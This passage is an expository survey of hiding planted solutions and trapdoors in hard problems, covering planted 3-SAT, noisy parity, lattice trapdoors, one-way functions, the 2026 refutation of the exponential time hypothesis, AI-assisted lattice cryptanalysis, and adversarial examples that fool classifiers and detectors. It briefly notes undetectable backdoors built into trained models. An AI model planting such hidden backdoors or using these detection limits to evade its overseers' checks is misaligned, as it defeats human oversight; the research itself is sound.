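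Detecting a planted solution takes far fewer clauses. One test is to count how often each variable appears plain and how often it appears negated, square the difference, and add up the squares. With a million variables and 4.27 clauses per variable, planting raises this total by about 185 standard deviations. With only 70,000 clauses, so few that most variables never appear, planting still raises it by about three standard deviations.

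In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, Achlioptas, Jia and Moore removed the bias by hiding both $A$ and its opposite. Every clause then contains at least one true and one false literal, and half of all literals agree with $A$. Jia and colleagues later found a way to hide a single assignment without the bias. They choose each sign pattern with probability proportional to $q^t$, where $t$ is its number of true literals, which makes clauses with many true literals rarer. True and false literals balance when $q^2+q=1$, so $q\approx0.618$.

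| 3-SAT clauses | One, two, three literals true (%) | Literals true (%) | Pairs of literals that agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, nothing planted | 37.5, 37.5, 12.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Naive planting | 42.9, 42.9, 14.3 | 57.1 | 42.9 |
| $A$ and its opposite | 50, 50, 0 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Balanced, $q=0.618$ | 57.3, 35.4, 7.3 | 50 | 38.2 |
| Deceptive, $q=0.3$ | 75.2, 22.6, 2.3 | 42.4 | 34.8 |
| Odd number true | 75, 0, 25 | 50 | 50 |

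Balancing single literals still leaves a bias in pairs of literals. When a setter hides $A$ and its opposite, WalkSAT, a local search program, uses that bias to finish in polynomial time. Once it happens to set a few variables to match one of the two assignments, it tends to set neighbouring variables to match the same one. By contrast, in Jia and colleagues' experiments at 5.5 clauses per variable, WalkSAT's running time grew exponentially on the balanced formulas with one hidden assignment.

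Lowering $q$ further makes the majority vote point away from $A$. Jia and colleagues call these formulas deceptive, and WalkSAT had even more difficulty solving them. But deception makes the planting easier to detect. At $q=0.3$ the literals lean slightly more strongly than in the naive formulas, though in the opposite direction, and the sum of squares does not depend on direction. A solver who suspects deception can also reverse the vote.

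### Parity equations and noise

Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, use distribution complexity, $r$, to measure how well a planting method hides its solution. If each literal's truth value under the planted assignment $A$ is written as $+1$ or $-1$, then $r$ is the smallest number of positions in a clause whose values have a nonzero average product. Naive planting has $r=1$ and balanced planting has $r=2$.

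A solver needs more clauses when $r$ is larger. Without knowing $A$, it can exploit a bias among $r$ literals by comparing clauses that share the same $r$ variables. There are about $m^2/2$ pairs among $m$ clauses, and each pair shares $r$ variables with a probability of order $n^{-r}$, so useful comparisons begin at around $n^{r/2}$ clauses.

In the last row of the table, every clause has an odd number of true literals, which gives $r=3$, the maximum for 3-SAT. Any two literals in a clause then look like independent coin flips. With a million variables, this comparison test needs about a billion clauses. Exhaustive search could detect the planting with about 4.27 million, because random formulas of that size have no solution.

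These formulas have another weakness. Requiring an odd number of true literals fixes the sum of three unknown bits modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves such equations quickly. The setter can block this attack by making a small share of the equations wrong, because errors build up as the solver adds equations. If 5 percent of them are wrong, the sum of 50 equations is right only 50.3 percent of the time. The resulting problem is called noisy parity. Its drawback for the setter is that $A$ no longer satisfies every clause.

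A setter who needs a fully satisfiable formula can accept a slightly smaller $r$. Feldman and colleagues give an example with four literals per clause, where the hidden solution makes one, two, three or four of them true with probabilities 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, respectively. Single literals and pairs show no bias. Bias first appears in triples, so $r=3$.

Feldman and colleagues proved that statistical-query algorithms, the same kind that fail on planted clique, need about $n^{r/2}$ clauses even to detect a planted solution, if they receive only one of $n^{r/2}$ possible values for each clause. As with planted clique, the proof is unconditional but doesn't cover Gaussian elimination. They conjecture that with noise the bound holds for every polynomial-time algorithm. An earlier version of the conjecture relied on a condition on the clause distribution, instead of noise, to exclude elimination.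 Applebaum and Lovett disproved that version by fixing some variables before eliminating.

A setter can also keep a private way to detect noisy parity. Suppose the unknowns in a small group of equations all cancel when the equations are added. The sum of the right-hand sides then contains only the noise, which is usually 0 if the equations are few and mostly correct. If the right-hand sides are random, the sum is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Ghosal and colleagues note that a small group of equations with unusually few distinct unknowns can serve as a secret key in an older encryption scheme. Whoever planted the group can use it to distinguish noisy parity from random data, apparently without outsiders being able to do the same.

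Setters can now hide several solutions at once. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) uses error-correcting codes to choose the sign patterns. With seven literals per clause, for example, a setter can hide one solution so that any six literals look random, or 15 solutions so that any two literals look random. The setter can choose how the solutions differ but cannot fix the whole list in advance, because a test could then check the listed assignments. These formulas need some noise to resist elimination. A programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, has used them to test solvers.

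### Refuting random formulas

Refuting a formula means establishing that it has no solution. A refutation algorithm must output "unsatisfiable" on most random formulas and never on a satisfiable one. In 2002 Uriel Feige conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for random 3-SAT formulas when the number of clauses is any fixed multiple of the number of variables, $n$, even if that is far too many clauses for the formulas to be satisfiable. A weaker version of the conjecture rules out only algorithms that also never output "unsatisfiable" when some assignment satisfies nearly all the clauses.

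A refutation algorithm would detect every fully satisfying planted assignment, whatever method the setter used. Detecting one known method can be much easier, as the naive planting shows. If Feige's hypothesis is true, a solver may still detect many carelessly hidden solutions, but any efficient test that rules out a hidden solution for most random formulas will sometimes do so for a formula that has one.

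Efficient algorithms refute random 3-SAT formulas once they have about $n^{3/2}$ clauses. Feldman and colleagues proved the hypothesis for statistical-query algorithms, with a lower bound close to $n^{3/2}$. For three-literal clauses, the bound comes from parity equations, which Gaussian elimination solves if they contain no noise. With noise, the hidden assignment violates some clauses, so apart from the noiseless case, the evidence at this number of clauses supports only the weaker version of the hypothesis. The faster 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 leave both versions open because they take more than polynomial time.

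### Hidden colourings

Graph colouring needs no such rebalancing. A solver has to colour a graph's vertices so that no two neighbours match. In *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) hide a solution by giving every vertex one of $q$ colours at random, then joining random pairs of differently coloured vertices until the average vertex has $c$ neighbours. Because the colours are interchangeable, a vertex's immediate surroundings give no hint of its colour. They call such planting quiet, meaning that the graph has the same large-scale properties as a random graph, apart from the extra solutions near the hidden one.

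Their calculations show what happens as $c$ grows, though they use methods from statistical physics and are not full proofs. At first the hidden colouring is one of enormously many, and planted and random graphs are asymptotically equivalent. Then colourings close to the hidden one outnumber all the rest. Eventually random graphs have no colouring, and only the planted solutions remain. Known algorithms find these easily once $c$ exceeds $(q-1)^2$.

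With five colours, a planted colouring becomes easy to find at an average of 16 neighbours per vertex. A random graph with $n$ vertices and an average of $c$ neighbours per vertex has about $5^n(4/5)^{cn/2}$ colourings in expectation, which tends to zero as $n$ grows if $c$ exceeds 14.43. Between 14.43 and 16, exhaustive search could tell planted graphs from random ones by checking whether a colouring exists, but every algorithm that Krzakala and Zdeborová tried failed to find one in polynomial time. With three colours there is no such hard range.

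A test can still do better than chance at telling planted graphs from random ones when the two are asymptotically equivalent. With five colours and an average of 12 neighbours, where the equivalence holds, a large random graph has about 288 triangles on average and a planted one about 270, with a standard deviation of about 17. Counting triangles therefore gives an advantage of roughly 0.4, however large the graph is. The equivalence does rule out a test whose error rates both fall to zero as the graph grows.

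Counting longer cycles also shows where $(q-1)^2$ comes from. The evidence from cycles of length $\ell$, measured as the squared shift in standard deviations, is about

$$\frac{(q-1)^2}{2\ell}\left(\frac{c}{(q-1)^2}\right)^{\ell}.$$

The sum over all lengths is finite when $c<(q-1)^2$ and infinite otherwise. Krzakala and Zdeborová found the same threshold by working out when a message-passing algorithm that starts with no information moves towards the hidden colouring.

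### Lattices with a trapdoor

In lattice cryptography, planting a solution can change the distribution of problems so little that even unlimited computation cannot detect the change. In one such problem, the setter publishes a table of numbers modulo $q$. The solver must find a small whole number for each column, not all zero, so that multiplying each column by its number and adding the results gives zero modulo $q$. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that solving random instances is at least as hard as approximately solving certain lattice problems in the worst case.

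A simple version of the planting starts with random columns and flips a coin for each one. The setter adds up the columns whose coins landed heads and appends minus that sum as a final column. The coin flips now give a solution made of zeros and ones. By a standard result called the leftover hash lemma, the total variation distance between this table and a completely random one is at most

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{q^n/2^{\,m-1}}.$$

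If $q^n=2^{3072}$ and there are 3,328 random columns, no test can distinguish a table with a hidden solution from a random one with an advantage above $2^{-129}$. A random table of this size already has about $2^{256}$ solutions of the same form, so one more makes almost no detectable difference. Finding any of these solutions is hard, but the setter already knows one.

One solution is of limited use, but Ajtai showed in 1999 how to hide a much stronger trapdoor, a complete set of independent short solutions, in a table that is still statistically close to random. Gentry, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan showed in 2008 how the owner of such a set can safely use it to find small numbers that combine the table's columns into any target column. Their method randomises the answer so that its distribution depends on the table and the target but essentially not on the trapdoor. The owner can therefore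 answer many challenges, for example to sign messages, without revealing the trapdoor.

Someone can infer that a trapdoor exists by watching the owner answer random challenges, provided the problem is hard for everyone else, but not by studying the table alone. In 2026, cryptographers built backdoors with a similar statistical guarantee into trained models.

### Problems aimed at one solver

A setter who has a solver's program can use it to find problems that the program gets wrong. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages are Hard on the Worst-Case*, proved that if P differs from NP, this is possible for every polynomial-time program that tries to decide whether formulas are satisfiable. For infinitely many input lengths, their procedure outputs at most three formulas, and the program is wrong about at least one of them.

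The setter first turns the program, $B$, into a search for solutions. Whenever $B$ accepts a formula, the search sets one variable to true and then to false, and runs $B$ on both resulting formulas. If $B$ rejects both, its three answers are inconsistent, so at least one is wrong. Otherwise the search continues with a formula that $B$ accepts. Once every variable has a value, the search checks the assignment. It therefore never reports a false solution and can fail only by missing a real one.

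Next the setter writes a formula $\Phi_n$ that is satisfiable exactly when the search misses a solution to some satisfiable formula of length $n$. This translation is feasible because $B$ runs in polynomial time. If P differs from NP, the search must fail on some formula at infinitely many lengths, and at those lengths $\Phi_n$ is satisfiable. The setter then runs the search on $\Phi_n$:

- If $B$ contradicts itself, the setter has a small set of formulas that includes an error.
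- If $B$ rejects $\Phi_n$, then $\Phi_n$ is itself an error.
- If the search finds a solution, that solution spells out a formula on which the search fails. Running the search on this formula exposes an error in one of the first two ways.

A setter who chooses at random among the formulas can make $B$ wrong at least one time in six at infinitely many lengths. For randomised solvers, Vereshchagin, in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, raised the error rate from about one in six to about one in three. So if P differs from NP, no efficient solver is reliable on every source that a setter can sample efficiently. However, the setter has to run the solver, and so needs more time than the solver does. Gutfreund and colleagues also describe a single source that is hard for every efficient solver, but sampling from it takes slightly more than polynomial time.

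The original procedure doesn't identify which formula $B$ gets wrong or supply the solution it missed. *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* (Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan, 2009) gives a procedure that does both, producing a satisfiable formula that the solver wrongly rejects and an assignment that satisfies it. That is enough for Professor Grouse, who may need longer to prepare the problem than Gauss will spend on it, because Gauss can check the answer once Grouse reveals it.

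These theorems do not address detection, because they do not compare the formulas with a reference distribution. The formula $\Phi_n$ encodes the solver's own program, and nothing in the proof disguises this, so an inspector might well recognise it. A self-contradiction also usefully warns the solver, because it proves that an answer is wrong whether or not anyone set a trap.

### Systems that defeat learning algorithms

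*Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024) constructs problems on which learning algorithms fail even with unlimited data. A dynamical system moves from state $x$ to state $F(x)$ at each step. The algorithm is given only examples of a state and its successor, and must learn the spectrum of the Koopman operator, which turns any measurement $g(x)$ into its value one step later, $g(F(x))$. The operator is linear even when $F$ is not, and its spectrum describes how the system oscillates, grows and decays.

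The adversary changes the system's behaviour while keeping it consistent with the system's structure and the data. For some well-studied classes of system, Colbrook and colleagues show that no sequence of algorithms, randomised or not, can guarantee a success rate above 50 percent. According to the University of Cambridge, the two main reasons for such failures are that an algorithm may be unable to tell when it has seen enough data, and that patterns in the system may be hidden or hard to distinguish. Some of these problems become solvable if the learner takes several limits in a fixed order, for example by first observing for longer and longer and then measuring more quantities. Collecting more data of every kind at once is generally not enough.

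The 50 percent figure is a limit on learning and doesn't measure how well a detector could distinguish adversarial systems from natural ones. The theorem doesn't include a distribution of natural systems for comparison, so it leaves open whether anyone could recognise an adversarial one. Colbrook and colleagues suggest that their systems may help explain why language models hallucinate, but this is an analogy that doesn't follow from the theorem.

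They also give algorithms that converge under conditions common in physical systems and provide error bounds for their results. In forecasts of Arctic sea ice, based on more than 40 years of data, these methods outperformed leading machine-learning models while using much less computation. When the conditions hold, a user can judge an answer by its error bound without knowing whether the system is natural or constructed.

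## When every efficient test must fail

Planted cliques and hidden formulas each rest on a conjecture about one kind of problem. More generally, two sources can be easy to sample, far apart in total variation distance and still computationally indistinguishable if and only if one-way functions exist. Oded Goldreich proved in 1990 that such pairs exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do, and Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions do.

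The theorem needs one-way functions only because the constructor has to produce the instances. A counting argument shows, without any assumption, that some sparse sets of strings look random to every efficient test. But there may be no fast way to produce members of such a set, so a constructor might not be able to use it.

### From a one-way function to a hidden source

A pseudorandom generator is a fast function that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a uniformly random one. If it turns $n$ bits into $2n$, the generator can produce at most $2^n$ of the $2^{2n}$ possible strings. A distinguisher with unlimited time can try every seed and output 1 if one of them yields the string it was given, which gives it an advantage of at least $1-2^{-n}$.

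The construction is simplest when the one-way function $f$ rearranges the $n$-bit strings, so that each string is the output of exactly one input. It takes two random $n$-bit strings $x$ and $r$ and outputs $f(x)$, then $r$, then one extra bit that records whether $x$ and $r$ share a 1 in an odd number of positions. This turns $2n$ bits into $2n+1$. The first $2n$ bits are perfectly random, and they determine the last one. But Goldreich and Levin proved that anyone who can guess the last bit noticeably better than chance can recover $x$, and so invert $f$.

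To get more bits, the generator sets the extra bit aside, uses the other $2n$ as a new seed and repeats. As when swapping many instances one at a time, a test's total advantage is at most the number of rounds times its best advantage on one round. Most one-way functions don't spread their outputs evenly, so much of the general proof is devoted to smoothing those outputs by hashing many of them together.

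The construction extends from coin flips to any natural source that a computer can simulate. The constructor runs the program that samples $R$ on pseudorandom bits instead of coin flips. If an efficient test could recognise the resulting instances, running the program and applying the test would distinguish the generator's output from coin flips. For example, sampling a random graph on 1,000 vertices takes 499,500 coin flips. A constructor who stretches a 256-bit seed can produce at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{499{,}500}$ possible graphs, but no efficient test should detect the difference.

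However, a hidden seed alone gives the constructor little advantage. If a computer can quickly check a solver's answers, an efficient solver must succeed about as often on these graphs as on random ones, since otherwise its success rate would distinguish the two. To cause harm, the constructor has to hide something useful, such as a clique or a backdoor, and each such structure needs its own argument that efficient tests can't detect it.

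### Detection without one-way functions

Suppose one-way functions do not exist, and a detector has the programs that sample $R$ and $C$. It can combine them into a function $F(b,r)$, which runs the constructor's program on the coin flips $r$ if $b=1$ and the natural program if $b=0$. Since $F$ is not one-way, some efficient inverter takes a typical output $x$ and returns a pair $(b,r)$ with $F(b,r)=x$. If only one of the sources can produce $x$, then $b$ identifies that source. For a pseudorandom generator, the inverter finds a seed, and the detector reruns the generator to check it.

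Usually both sources could have produced $x$, and an inverter might then always return $b=0$. The detector must therefore choose at random among all the pairs that lead to $x$. Impagliazzo and Luby showed in 1989 that an efficient algorithm can make this choice almost perfectly if one-way functions do not exist. Roughly, the algorithm looks for a pair that also matches a random fingerprint that is just long enough for about one pair to match.

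If $x$ is three times as likely under $C$ as under $R$, and both programs use the same number of coin flips, then three quarters of the pairs have $b=1$. A randomly chosen $b$ therefore equals 1 with exactly the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to "constructed" when half of all instances are. A detector that outputs this $b$ has an advantage of

$$\tfrac12\sum_x\frac{(C(x)-R(x))^2}{C(x)+R(x)}\;\ge\;d_{TV}(C,R)^2,$$

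up to a small error from imperfect inversion. For sources at distance 0.9, that is at least 0.81. By drawing many pairs and taking a majority vote, the detector can get close to 0.9, the most that unlimited computation could achieve.

The guarantee covers typical instances, so the detector can still misclassify rare ones. It also holds at infinitely many input sizes but not necessarily all of them, and the gaps between those sizes may be enormous. A function is one-way only if it is hard to invert at every large size, so one that isn't one-way can still be hard to invert at the size the solver faces.

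Needing the constructor's program is a more serious limitation. Suppose a teacher rolled a ten-sided die 600 times years ago and has written the same 600-digit number on the board every day since. The statistical distance between this source and freshly rolled numbers is $1-10^{-600}$. Anyone who knows the number will recognise it, but a new pupil who sees it once cannot tell whether it was freshly rolled, even with unlimited computation.

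The detector sometimes doesn't need to know the exact program. If it knows only that the program is fast and $\ell$ bits long, $F$ can start by picking a random program of that length. This divides the odds in favour of "constructed" by at most $2^\ell$. If a 1,000-bit program stretches 10,000 bits to 20,000, its outputs are at least $2^{10{,}000}$ times likelier under the generator than under coin flips, so a factor of at least $2^{9{,}000}$ remains. The teacher's program has to contain the number itself, which takes about 1,993 bits, and this cancels all the evidence because $10^{600}$ is about $2^{1{,}993}$.

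### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In his 1995 essay, Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, which differ in which problems are hard. Professor Grouse's chances of humiliating Gauss with a problem he can't solve vary from world to world, and so do a detector's chances of telling whether a hard task was adversarially constructed.

| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do | Detecting distant sources |
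|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as good | Nothing: if Grouse can check an answer, Gauss can find it | Feasible |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist but are hard to find | Spend about as long finding a problem as Gauss spends solving it | Feasible on typical instances |
| Pessiland | Problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | Pose problems that neither of them can solve | Feasible on typical instances |
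| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Pose problems that only Grouse can solve | Impossible for some sources |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Also share the solution with the other pupils by talking openly in front of Gauss | Impossible for some sources |

In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, a setter can pose problems that only the setter can solve, and some constructed sources cannot be detected by any efficient test. In Pessiland and Heuristica, detection is possible, subject to limits on input sizes and on knowledge of the constructor's program.

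Pessiland is the surprising case, because hard problems are plentiful there but Grouse still can't use them to hide a planted solution. If Grouse plants a solution by a method that Gauss knows, Gauss can invert the method, recover Grouse's coin flips and read off the solution. Natural instances have no such coin flips and may remain unsolved. A pupil in Pessiland who gets stuck therefore has some evidence that nobody planted a solution.

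Nobody knows which of these worlds we live in. If the planted clique conjecture is true, we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, because planting a clique would then be a one-way function.

Some constructors would escape detection even in Algorithmica, where P equals NP. For example, the lattice tables with a hidden solution contain no evidence of their construction, so a faster algorithm would have nothing to find. The trapdoor would no longer give the setter an advantage, though, because anyone could find a short solution without it.

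### The fall of the exponential time hypothesis

P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he still believes P ≠ NP and doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime. He also pointed out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. Constructors would then lose their guarantee but little else. A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't give them a guarantee either, because Heuristica and Pessiland would still be possible.

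The exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was a much stronger claim: for some constant $c>0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. As Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

for $m$ clauses, and it also counts the solutions. The same bound holds for clauses of any fixed length, which refutes the strong exponential time hypothesis as well. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a similar algorithm on October 16 with 14 million tokens of output and no human input.

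Simpler proofs followed quickly. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a version by Shiva Kintali in which, for every fixed $\varepsilon>0$, an algorithm runs in time $2^{\varepsilon n}$ times a polynomial whose size depends on $\varepsilon$. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained, 18-page proof. According to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and proof approaches but credit themselves with the main ideas.

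The improvement over exponential time appears extremely slowly as the number of variables $n$ grows. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, the exponent in OpenAI's bound is about $0.97n$ for a million variables. It falls to $0.1n$ only when $n$ is around $2^{20{,}000}$. A branching algorithm from 1985 already solves 3-SAT in about $2^{0.69n}$ steps at every size. Szeider calculated the threshold of $2^{131071}$ for the faster version in an appendix of OpenAI's paper. The algorithm in the main text is plain exhaustive search below $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the conflict-driven search that practical SAT solvers use.

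The new bound doesn't easily carry over to other problems. Any problem whose solutions are easy to check can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation may need many more variables. If a problem with $n$ unknowns becomes a formula with $n^2$ variables, solving it in time $2^{o(n^2)}$ may be far slower than trying all $2^n$ possibilities. Fortnow notes that, for this reason, the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or subset sum. Subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, which is far faster than what OpenAI achieved.

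For planted clique, translating the problem into a formula makes it slower to solve. The usual formula has at least one variable per vertex, so for a million vertices the new algorithm's exponent is close to a million. Checking every set of 34 vertices takes only about $2^{550}$ steps, and that search is consistent with the planted clique conjecture, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. As Fortnow puts it, the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its implications false.

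One consequence does reach one-way functions. Fortnow passes on an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that a problem whose solutions a computer can check in $T$ steps is solvable in time

$$2^{O\left(T(\log\log T)^3/\sqrt{\log T}\right)}.$$

If a function takes only a constant times $n$ steps to compute, an attacker can therefore invert it in subexponential time. But for a function that takes $n\log n$ steps, the bound on the attack's running time is already worse than exhaustive search. The bound also never comes near polynomial time, so it doesn't rule out one-way functions, which only have to resist polynomial-time attacks.

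### Lattices and artificial cryptanalysts

Lattice problems are among the most important candidates for one-way functions, and one of them, learning with errors (LWE), is itself a detection problem. The solver is given many linear equations in $n$ unknowns with random coefficients modulo $q$. The right-hand sides are random in the reference distribution, while in the planted distribution a secret list of numbers satisfies every equation up to a small error. LWE resembles noisy parity, except that every equation is slightly off instead of a few being completely wrong.

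AI systems now play a large part in attacking such problems. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. HAWK was then a candidate US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

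That result broke a scheme but did not refute the kind of assumption the theorems use. If an attack that should take $2^{128}$ steps takes $2^{64}$, the scheme is no longer secure at that key size. But the number of steps still grows exponentially after the exponent is halved, so a larger key would restore the lost security, though it would make the scheme less efficient.

Four months later, a different attack weakened an assumption without breaking the schemes. It concerns structured lattices, in which a short block of numbers determines many coefficients by a fixed algebraic rule. The structure makes keys smaller, and the US standards ML-KEM (for agreeing on keys) and ML-DSA (for signatures) both use it. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure. An internal Claude model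 found a quantum algorithm that exploits it.

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the algorithm's running time as $n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\log n}$ for $k$ blocks of length $n$, ignoring polynomial factors in the input length. This is quasi-polynomial when the rank, $k$, is fixed. CIRG includes several cryptographers who saw the results before publication. At the standards' block length of 256, $n^{\log_2 n}$ would be only $2^{64}$, but the dependence on rank and the hidden constants make the attack impractical. CIRG estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The standards also raise security by adding blocks while keeping $n$ at 256, and the speed-up appears only as $n$ grows.

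Cryptographers disagree about how much the result weakens the assumption. Before the paper appeared, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that structured LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and asked why standards bodies hadn't accepted the larger keys of generic LWE. After it appeared, he added that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve the dependence on rank, according to Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026). Steven Galbraith, a cryptographer at the University of Auckland, called the result "over-hyped" in News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make real systems easier to break.

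The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis has also led to non-quantum attacks on structured lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents an analysis that ChatGPT wrote, prompted by the cryptographer Nigel Smart. In the simplest case, the secret consists of $n$ zeros and ones, the modulus $q$ is a power of two, and each error takes one of $W$ consecutive values. An equation that holds modulo $q$ also holds modulo any smaller power of two, so the attacker can keep only the lowest $r$ bits of every number. With $r$ about $\log_2W+2$, a single block of equations still determines the secret, except with probability at most $2^{-n}$.

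The remaining problem is a network of about $nr$ connected bits. If a theorem about such networks from the work on 3-SAT holds, the problem could be solved in time $2^{O(nr/\sqrt{\log(nr)})}$. This is subexponential only if $\log W$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, so the errors have to stay very small. The method would start to help only at astronomically large sizes. Smart presents it as a derivation for mathematicians to review and does not claim a practical attack.

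Attacks have weakened generic LWE less. In *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from $n+o(n)$ Samples*, Hu (2026) proves that a classical algorithm can distinguish planted equations from random ones in time $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$, for certain ranges of errors and moduli. The divisor $\ln\ln n$ grows slowly, from about 2.6 when $n$ is a million to 5.4 when $n$ is $10^{100}$. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on generic lattices and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice cryptosystem.

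| Problem | Time for a 2026 algorithm | Computer | Faster than every exponential? | Polynomial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured LWE, fixed rank | $n^{O(\log n)}$ | Quantum | Yes | No |
| 3-SAT | $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ | Classical | Yes | No |
| Generic LWE, certain parameters | $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ | Classical | Yes | No |

Theorists define computational indistinguishability only against polynomial-time tests, so none of these algorithms refutes it. Someone hiding structure in an actual file instead needs a guarantee about how much computation detection takes at one particular size. ML-KEM has so far met this requirement, but HAWK did not.

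### Grounds for believing in hardness

Most hardness assumptions rest on a record of failed attacks, and that record has become harder to interpret. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow cautioned that nobody could be completely confident in strong assumptions such as the strong exponential time hypothesis, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon, and that hypothesis lasted another ten years.

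Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, drafted a comparison of such beliefs about two years before the refutation and published it afterwards as Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Gasarch finds the failure to solve SAT quickly less persuasive evidence that it is hard than the fact that a fast algorithm for it would solve every problem in NP quickly. The 3SUM conjecture, which says that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes essentially $n^2$ steps, had no such support, because only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM.

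*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) refuted that conjecture in October with an algorithm that takes $n^{1.9992}$ steps. On a list of a billion numbers, that would save less than 2 percent of the steps, ignoring constants. A tiny improvement can be enough to refute an assumption that names an exact exponent, whereas even many large improvements may not refute a claim that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

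Announced attacks can also fail. In 2026 Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which would have done far more damage than Anthropic's attack. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that on August 15 Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry showed that the algorithm discards information it needs, so correcting the analysis could not make it work.

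Decades of human failure to solve a problem are now weaker evidence that it is hard, since a model working without human input refuted a hypothesis from 1999. AI may also provide better evidence, if capable models search hard for an attack and find none. CIRG treats Anthropic's failure to find a better attack on generic lattices as meaningful evidence for their security. The strength of that evidence depends on the effort, and Galbraith notes that Anthropic hasn't reported how long the project ran or how much computing it used. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they couldn't break, and how much work they put into each.

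Assuming that one-way functions exist is safer than making any of the specific assumptions, because only one candidate has to be one-way. Levin described a single function that is one-way if any function is. It reads part of its input as a short program, runs that program on the rest for a limited time, and outputs the result along with the program. An algorithm that inverted it on nearly all inputs could invert every fast function, since each corresponds to some fixed short program that appears with constant probability. But a constructor still has to choose a particular problem. If someone hides a trapdoor in a structured lattice and that lattice problem turns out to be easy, the hardness of planted clique doesn't help them.

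## Inputs built to fool a model

A change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier name the wrong object in a photograph. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. The attacker doesn't need a hard problem, because the model fails even though the correct answer is usually obvious to a person. The model also doesn't have to detect every constructed input, only those it would get wrong, because an altered photograph that it still classifies correctly does no harm.

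### Small changes

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that flagging a suspicious photograph is almost as hard as classifying it correctly, if we ignore computing time. Many researchers have built detectors on the assumption that flagging is easier.

Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most a distance $\varepsilon$, measured for example by the largest change to any pixel. A detector either names a class or rejects the image. It is robust on a natural image $x$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every other image within $\varepsilon$. The first condition rules out detectors that reject everything. A classifier cannot reject, so it is robust only if it correctly classifies every image within the given distance. Tramèr proved that any detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$ yields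 a classifier robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ on at least as large a share of natural images.

The idea comes from error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits one bit as one of two codewords, 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because turning one codeword into the other takes three flips. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer codeword. In general, a code that detects $d$ errors can correct $d/2$. In Tramèr's proof, natural images correspond to codewords.

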